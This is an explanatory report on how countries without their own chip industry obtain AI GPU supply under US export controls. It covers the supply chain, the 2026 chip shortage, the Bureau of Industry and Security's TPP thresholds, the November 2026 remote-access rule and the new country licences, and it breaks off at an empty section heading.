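# How countries without their own chip industry secure long-term GPU supply under export controls

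## What AI compute is and who supplies it

AI compute is the computing capacity that companies, universities and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from specialised processors called GPUs or AI chips, and a few firms in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea design and make nearly all of the best ones. A country without its own chip industry can import chips or rent time on chips located elsewhere. Both options are subject to US export rules, under which the US government decides who may receive most of the best chips. Besides money, a government therefore needs a place in the manufacturers' queue and US approval, and it needs both again every few years.

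### From one chip to a data centre

The GPU, or graphics processing unit, was first made to draw images for computer games. AI needs similar arithmetic. An AI model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, a job that splits into many small multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. GPUs do this far more efficiently than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) trace how Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, adapted its GPUs further for this work. In 2017 it added circuits called tensor cores. The first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, doing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock. Later versions handle larger tables and shorter numbers. A chip processes more numbers per second when the numbers are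 shorter, so two accurate speed figures for the same chip can differ several times over.

A server is a computer that holds several GPUs together with ordinary processors, memory and network links. Fast cables join many servers into a cluster so that they can work on one job. The data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its grid connection and cooling plant. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) reports that AI sites each draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and that racks of servers drawing more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts need liquid cooling because air alone can't carry the heat away.

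Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. For a large model, thousands of chips share this work, and they have to sit close together because they constantly exchange results. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less hardware per request, but requests keep arriving and increase with the number of users. The difference matters to a government dividing its budget, because ten thousand chips in one cluster can train a model that the same chips spread across twenty ministries probably cannot.

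Chips differ so much that analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a 2022-generation Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This measure is crude because it leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that supplies much of the public data on chips, has built a separate index for inference. On that index, Nvidia's recent GB300 does eight times the work of the older H200, although its lead in raw 8-bit operations is far smaller. This index also needs to be used with care, because the GB300's real throughput in a check with the model Kimi K3 was about half the computed figure, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

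### The supply chain, followed through one chip

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Google's chip line is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. China's Huawei is the main designer outside the United States, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that it will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

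The design then goes to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it onto discs of silicon called wafers and cuts these into individual dies. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AMD and Google also depend on TSMC, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of these American rivals still waits for the same factories. TSMC has begun production in Arizona and plans five more plants there as part of a $165 billion investment.

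A fast die needs data delivered quickly, so each AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate computer memory. In the 1990s there were more than 20 significant producers, but repeated price crashes bankrupted one after another. The survivors' memory of those crashes contributes substantially to the shortage described below.

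The next step is packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts the dies and memory on a common base. Nearly every major AI chip goes through a TSMC process called CoWoS. Almost all of this work happens in Taiwan, so Epoch can use customs records to estimate where the chips end up (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

Server assembly is spread over more countries than the earlier stages of the supply chain. The available trade figures cover a wider class of AI-related goods, so they give only a rough picture. Asia accounts for 65% of world exports of these goods, according to an analysis by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, reported by The Asset. China exports the most, followed by Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and Japan are also in the top ten. Mexico's exports grew fastest in 2025, by 62%.

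Installation is the one step where the importing country itself controls scarce inputs, namely land, permits and electricity. Cruzes points out that companies can install computing equipment fairly quickly, while substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer. GPUs can therefore arrive before the site has the power and cooling to run them.

### Location, operator and chip supplier

"Having" a data centre involves at least three separate relationships, which public debate tends to treat as one. Imagine a data centre in Indonesia that Microsoft runs on Nvidia chips. Indonesian law applies to it because it is in Indonesia. American law also applies because Microsoft is an American company, and would do so wherever the data centre was. American export rules govern the supply of its chips, and would do so even if an Indonesian company ran it.

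*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can claim legal authority over activity on its territory and over its own nationals and companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored. In the paper's sample of 775 projects outside the United States, American companies operate about half by investment value. The paper counts a company as the operator if it runs the data centre or sells cloud services from it, but not if it only lends money or supplies hardware. A legal claim gives a government control, according to the paper, only if the company cooperates or the government can enforce the claim.

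Export controls mainly affect chips that a supplier has not yet delivered, while an operator can restrict or monitor the use of chips that are already running. Richardson and colleagues therefore regard operators as a way to complement export controls. A host country that relies on a foreign operator and foreign chips can be denied new chips and restricted or monitored in its use of the ones it already hosts.

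The term "sovereign AI" is a poor guide to who owns or controls the hardware. Nvidia uses it for projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate for national purposes. Such projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states appear to own most of them. Cruzes would also ask whether the country has people and tools on site to see what the systems are doing and change it. He works for Ciena, which makes network equipment, and his paper gives networks a large role, but the question is fair because a ministry can own every server in a data center and still need a foreign contractor when something fails.

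### Why one purchase is not enough

The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a government that bought 1% of the total today and then stopped buying would hold 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two. Growth may be settling at a slightly lower rate, since Epoch's October 2026 figures show the compute sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the government's share would take about two and a half years to fall to 0.1%.

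The government's chips would still work, but they would fall behind new ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while prices doubled about every five years and power consumption about every fifteen. If those rates held for another five years, a new chip would do roughly eleven times the work of today's for twice the price and a quarter more electricity. In a country with a weak grid, electricity may matter most, because a new server could do about nine times as much work with the power an old one uses. Sales also shift quickly to newer chips. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Using its inference model, Epoch estimates that the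 next platform, Vera Rubin, will do about 2.2 times the work of the GB300 per chip.

Old chips have nonetheless held their price. CNAS cites two industry analyses showing that an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier, and Meta has said it will keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it can't get new servers fast enough. A stock of ageing chips is therefore an asset as long as the shortage lasts. Whether it is enough depends on what the country wants to do with it. Running existing models for a tax office is much less demanding than training new models to compete with companies that replace their hardware with each generation.

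### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, companies that wanted to expand their compute most often ran short of electricity. In 2026 the main constraint became the supply of chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. Utilisation of its production lines for 3-nanometre chips, which the newest Nvidia and Google products need, rose from around 70% in early 2025 to about 100% late in the year, and at times higher, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. CNAS reports that customers have booked the next generation of capacity through 2028. They have also reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona plant whose construction had not begun.

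Chip makers could have built more capacity, but they held back because of what happened during the pandemic, when customers double-booked orders and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that then failed to appear. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI spending took off. They have since increased investment, and TSMC's budget for 2026 is near the top of a range of $52–56 billion, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). But a new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer.

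Memory may stay scarce for longer than processing dies. Prices for some working memory rose by more than 600% in 2025, and prices for storage memory by more than 300%. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it for AI takes a lot of capacity away from memory for phones and laptops. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030, whereas Wei expects TSMC's supply to catch up with demand in 2027. Suppliers have some interest in describing their products as scarce, but CNAS collected the same complaint from buyers, including Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The packaging shortage had eased by the spring but not ended, and analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of it.

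Electricity still limits AI compute. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and getting a grid connection in the United States can take years. Limited power also holds back chip supply, because companies that expect to lack power order fewer chips, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand.

Chip supply still grew. Google's chip shipments, measured in compute, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But buyers can afford more chips than the factories can make. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, and in May Epoch AI described AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

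Epoch AI estimates that those five companies, the hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller buyers wait behind them partly because manufacturers sell much of their output under long contracts, which makes it unavailable to anyone else at any price. TSMC also holds back capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less. It reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. A government making a one-time purchase of a few thousand chips has neither the order history nor the volume to get priority. This strongly suggests that small buyers wait longest, but it is an inference from how suppliers allocate capacity, not from measured waiting times.

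An uncertain export licence makes a buyer's position worse. In March 2026, when regulatory doubts held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity it had reserved for those sales to Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already placed firm orders for. China is a special case in American policy, but any customer whose licence might not come through looks less attractive to a supplier that can sell everything it makes. CNAS concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips.

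### Four ways to obtain compute over several years

A country without its own chip industry can buy chips, reserve capacity from a cloud company, invite a foreign operator to build data centers locally, or negotiate terms with the government that controls the chips. The last option is the least familiar. CEPA likens large chip allocations to agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation, citing the United Arab Emirates as an example. When the US government considered letting the Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the discussion focused on where the chips would be located, who would operate them, and what obligations would come with access.

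| Route | What the country gets | Who can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | Hardware of its own, for any user it chooses; it must also find the building, power and staff | The US government, by refusing a licence for the next delivery; the chip maker, by serving other customers first |
| Reserve cloud capacity | Compute without construction; the provider bears the cost of replacing old chips, and the country owns nothing when the contract ends | The cloud company; its home government; the government of the country where the data centre stands |
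| Host a foreign operator | A data centre under its own territorial law; a share of the capacity only if the contract grants one | The operator; the operator's home government; the US government, for new chips |
| Agree terms between governments | An understanding on chip numbers over several years, with conditions on location, operator and use | Either government, including a later one that wants different terms |

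Countries combine these routes, and the Emirati talks covered hosting as well as allocation. The choice between buying and renting depends partly on which kind of interruption worries a country more. If deliveries stop, a country that owns its chips can keep running them but has no guarantee of replacements. Renting leaves replacement to the provider, but the country could lose access within hours.

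### How compute is spread across countries

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch's import data of October 2026. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker. The American share rose from 60–63% between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures.

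The Chinese figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents using two independent methods, one of which includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. That is roughly a sixth of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million, but ChinaTalk considers its estimate accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Elsewhere the amounts are small. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the major AI data centres that European countries have publicly reported appear to have less computing power together than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian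 trade article, cites an Oxford University count that found only 33 countries with data centres able to train or run AI models, of which 24 had chips suited to training advanced models.

Countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18% of the compute added since 2022, according to Epoch's totals. That share overstates how much compute those countries operate themselves, because import records show where chips arrive rather than who operates them, and CNAS notes that most American chip exports involve American firms building data centres abroad.

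## American export rules on AI chips as of December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which it writes and enforces. As of December 2026, companies can ship Nvidia's best chips to most countries without a licence. They need one if the chips are going to any of about 45 listed countries, or are for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Since 19 November 2026, they have also needed one if they know the chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides a large amount of computing power to such companies.

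### Why US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers a server in a Brazilian bank even if its Nvidia chips were made in Taiwan, installed in the server in Malaysia, and never entered the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a legal commentary on an earlier set of controls, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over goods made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if they derive from American technology. That technology can be the chip's design, the software used to design it, or factory equipment designed in the United States. Nvidia's chips qualify by their design alone, but a chip designed in Europe or Asia can qualify through the software or equipment.

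Under the version for AI chips, as worded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule*, US law covers an item only if it meets two tests. The product test concerns what the item is and what technology went into it, and the destination test concerns where it is going. In January 2025, BIS extended the destination test to the whole world through that rule, a much larger regulation described below. It has since repealed most of the regulation but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

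An item can be under US law without needing a licence. A data centre in Poland, for example, can usually buy Nvidia chips without one, but the chips remain under US law, and selling them later to a Russian company without a licence would be illegal. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. When a distributor in Singapore sells Nvidia servers to a company in Indonesia, the sale is a reexport, and the distributor has to check whether it needs a licence. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made chip that is under US law remains under it after a foreign manufacturer builds the chip into a board or a server.

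Because BIS already claims authority over the chips wherever they go, it can extend the licence requirement to another country just by adding that country to the list of destinations, as it did for five countries in November.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a blacklist whose members need a licence for American goods, or temporarily ban exports to the company. It can't seize servers abroad, in Jakarta for example, so its power over foreign buyers depends mostly on their need for future deliveries.

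### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures a chip's power as total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a two-part legal commentary on the November rule, gives the formula, which can be written as:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The TPP formula includes a factor of two because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately when they state a chip's speed. The manufacturer's figure already includes that factor, so TPP is that figure multiplied by the bit length. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

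The same commentary gives the newer B300 a TPP of 54,000, which is 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, multiplied by the bit length of four. A chip that does twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP either way, so a manufacturer can't raise a chip's score merely by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

A chip falls into the main controlled class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, according to Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into the class if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. BIS introduced the density test in 2023 because buyers could otherwise have combined many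 small uncontrolled chips into a machine as powerful as one built from controlled chips.

Total processing performance (TPP) is as crude a measure as a count of H100-equivalents, but an exporter can calculate it from a chip's data sheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security now uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of many chips, to measure how much computing power a data centre provides to particular customers.

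### From October 2022 to the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment on 7 October 2022, mainly targeting China. The 2022 definition of a controlled chip included the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped that condition and added a performance density test.

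The 2023 revision also extended the chip controls to many countries besides China. BIS places countries that raise national security concerns in Group D:1, those that raise concerns about missile technology in D:4, and those under a US arms embargo in D:5. Partners that get easier treatment are in A:5 and A:6. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reports that the revision required a licence to export controlled chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. These countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Egypt, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

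BIS judged applications to sell to these countries by two different standards. For China, Macau and the D:5 countries it applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant showed good reason for an exception. For the others it applied a presumption of approval. That presumption did not cover a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai was treated as a Chinese company.

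Countries can move between groups, so a government making a ten-year plan can't treat its present group as permanent. Cyprus is on the 2023 list of D:5 countries but not on the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which adds Nicaragua. Katten's list has 24 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Iraq, Lebanon and Cambodia.

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send controlled chips to any country, and sorted countries into three tiers by how easily a buyer could get an exemption or a licence (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025).

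The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Buyers there could have used an exemption. The bottom tier, Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, faced a presumption of denial. Most countries were in the middle tier, which had a presumption of approval up to a cap for each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these caps in total processing performance (TPP). Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier although both belong to the European Union and NATO.

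Small buyers could have avoided the caps, because each customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could have applied for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. They would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The rule also put the trained parameters of the most advanced unpublished models under export control.

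None of this took effect in practice. Chip companies and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the text in its regulations for another eighteen months, and lawyers were unsure which parts still applied because some provisions restated older guidance.

The announcement opened at least one loophole that BIS later tried to close. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that BIS issued guidance in 2026 that it would enforce licence requirements for China-based companies even when their offices or data centres were in other countries. Nobody outside the companies and the government seems to know how many chips had reached such companies before the guidance.

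According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore apparently rent a thousand of them in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, which the National Law Review commentary attributes largely to data centres built for Chinese customers and partly to smuggling.

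### The control on data centres abroad

The November 2026 rule is mainly a response to this rental trade. Its official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Following an executive order, both documents use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this does not affect which chips the rule covers.

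The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. It is an interim final rule, which means it already binds companies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. For data centres already providing the restricted service, the rule starts after 90 days. Some press reports have wrongly applied that delay to the whole rule. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have 30 days to arrive.

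The main new control, in section 744.24 of the regulations, applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence to send controlled chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. As before, a company counts as based there if its ultimate parent is. The National Law Review commentary translates the threshold into hardware:

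| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each holding 72 B300 chips, are enough to exceed the threshold. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) calls the threshold notably low and says the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much without a licence. This is a fair comparison of size, but the earlier figure limited what a customer could import in a year, while the new one limits what restricted companies can use at any time.

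BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if their physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Large cloud companies build their networks to do this. An operator with sites in three countries may therefore have to count all of them, or separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

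The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not settle whether to combine the two amounts. A cautious operator would combine them, since the control refers to access by "companies" in the plural, but BIS has not said plainly that operators must.

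The control also covers indirect access. According to BIS, a data centre can be serving a restricted company even if its own customer is, say, a Japanese firm, if that firm is training models for the restricted company, taking part in their training, or supplying models to it. The last case could be very broad, because many AI developers sell access to their models to anyone who pays, and a data centre usually cannot know who all those buyers are.

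BIS has made chip sellers responsible for much of the work of investigating their buyers. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. Under the new rule, BIS also expects the seller to collect information on the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre with no Chinese customers can therefore lose a delivery because its records are poor or because local privacy law prevents it from sharing them.

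If a data centre imports chips for permitted customers and later provides more than the threshold amount to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or another company, must obtain the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement.

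Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. An operator that applied on 1 December would need a decision from BIS within eleven weeks, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens if the decision is late. The rule also does not define "significant", though it presumably means the same 12 million TPP. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which again threatens the operator's next delivery rather than the chips it already has.

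There is one exemption, for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shopping site's recommendation system. The data centre must use the relevant computing power for nothing else, and the supplier must file details with BIS. Katten warns that the rule's introductory explanation appears to contradict itself on this point, because it also lets operators serving such systems continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence.

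BIS will decide everything else case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial. It has not said what would persuade it to approve an application. Licence exceptions, which let exporters skip an application for other kinds of trade, do not apply.

The rule as written does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore, in principle, rent computing power in Texas without the licence required for renting it in Thailand. BIS says it is concerned about access through third countries, but the difference is hard to justify from the Thai operator's point of view.

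### The older control and the dispute over it

BIS also announced a new reading of section 744.23(a)(3), a 2023 control that requires a licence to supply controlled chips "for" a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. Most companies took this to mean chips that the restricted company itself would receive. BIS now says the control has always also covered chips that the restricted company pays for, directly or through someone else, and chips in a data centre where that company is the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power.

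This reading has no minimum size, so it can apply to a data centre far below the 12 million threshold. It also covers earlier deployments, so a data centre built in Johor in 2024 for a single Chinese tenant would, in BIS's view, have needed a licence from the start. BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) calls the change an "expansive 'clarification'". Morrison Foerster describe BIS's statements about earlier deployments as contestable, and the National Law Review commentary openly mocks them.

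The objection has substance because BIS advised the industry in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and companies signed contracts on that basis. BIS can answer that its new reading covers shipping chips on behalf of a restricted company, which is an export in the ordinary sense, but not the rental service that follows. That answer is stronger for a data centre built to order for a Chinese tenant than for one whose customers became mostly Chinese after it opened.

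WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority to impose the new data-centre control. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. Challengers could argue that BIS would not have sought this authority if it already had it. No court has ruled on the question, and companies must comply with the rule in the meantime. A host country would take a considerable risk by planning its supply around the chance that a judge will strike the rule down.

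### Licences for five more countries

The November rule separately requires a licence for controlled chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within them. The requirement applies whatever the chips will be used for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. Legal 500 estimates that this brings the destination list from about 40 countries to about 45. The United Arab Emirates, which was already on the list, has had special terms since July 2026.

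BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The last two factors depend on the importing government rather than the applicant. BIS can therefore refuse a careful Malaysian company's application because of how Malaysia polices other companies, and the Malaysian government can improve every local buyer's chances by policing them better.

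The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or the end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. An exporter using this exemption must report each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review summary, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, these reports will give BIS a detailed record of what American companies install in these countries.

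The wording appears to cover either the recipient or the user, so an American cloud company that rents a building from a Malaysian landlord should still qualify, but a Malaysian company that buys the same chips to offer the same service does not. This exemption is the clearest case in the current rules where the operator's nationality, rather than the data centre's location, decides whether a licence is needed.

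A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to the rule's official text, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or placement in a less favourable country group.

Direct sales to D:5 countries and to companies based there still face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a narrow exception for some less powerful chips going to China and Macau. The November rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make on the companies whose designs they produce.

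### The same chips with three operators

Suppose a server manufacturer in Taiwan has three customers. The first is an American cloud company with ordinary business customers, few of them Chinese. The second is a local telecom company that serves local users, and the third is a local operator that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm. The table shows what each sale requires for a data centre in Malaysia and for one in Poland, where no destination licence is required.

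| Operator and customers | In Malaysia | In Poland |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, ordinary customers | No licence; the manufacturer files monthly reports | No licence |
| Local telecom company, local users | Licence, because of the destination | No licence |
| Local operator renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm | Licence, because of both the destination and the use | Licence, because of the use |

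The American company avoids the Malaysian licence only because of where it is headquartered. That exemption covers only the destination requirement. If the company rented 1,000 H100s to the same Chinese firm, the manufacturer would need a licence in either country, because the data-centre control has no exception for American operators.

The telecom company poses no obvious risk in either country, but in Malaysia its supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. In Poland the supplier can ship immediately if it has adequate information on the telecom company's customers. If the telecom company refused to provide any, the law would presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, and the Polish sale would then need a licence.

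The last operator's thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold, so the data-centre control applies in both countries. The manufacturer needs an export licence if it knows about the Chinese contract before it ships the chips, but the operator needs the licence if it signs the contract after they have arrived. If the Chinese firm was already using the chips before 19 November 2026, the operator must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

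Smaller contracts can be harder to judge. Seven hundred H100s come to 11.1 million TPP, so renting them to the Chinese firm would not trigger the data-centre control. If the Polish data centre had 5,000 H100s in total, the Chinese firm would be using 14% of its capacity and the manufacturer would need no licence. But if it had 1,000, the share would be 70%, and the manufacturer would need a licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 control. In Malaysia, the manufacturer would need a licence in both cases because the operator is not American.

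## The case for aligning with the United States and hosting its companies

In countries such as Malaysia, American operators need fewer licences than local ones, and some governments see this as a reason to host them. These governments argue that every importer needs American chips and approval, so the most secure supply goes to a partner whose loss would hurt the United States.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest with this approach. "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging," its ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in a May 2026 speech, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, uses the phrase "Collaborative Sovereignty" for a similar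 idea, that a country becomes technologically sovereign through deep alliances rather than alone. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told the business news service EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network.

### What the host offers

A host country can offer American companies something they struggle to get at home, which in 2026 is often electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections in the United States, where a new AI campus can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery plant,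 due in 2027, that will supply one gigawatt around the clock.

Other countries offer electricity or land. Paraguay has abundant hydropower, and in 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the American company Crusoe Energy build its first Latin American data centre there with a local partner, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026). The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial site north of Manila for electronics manufacturing. However, *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports controversy at the site of the first planned hub over possible environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities.

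A government friendly to the United States can still lose an American company's project if its power is expensive. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and dropped a Norwegian site. Both countries are close American allies and had permission to import chips.

### What each side gets

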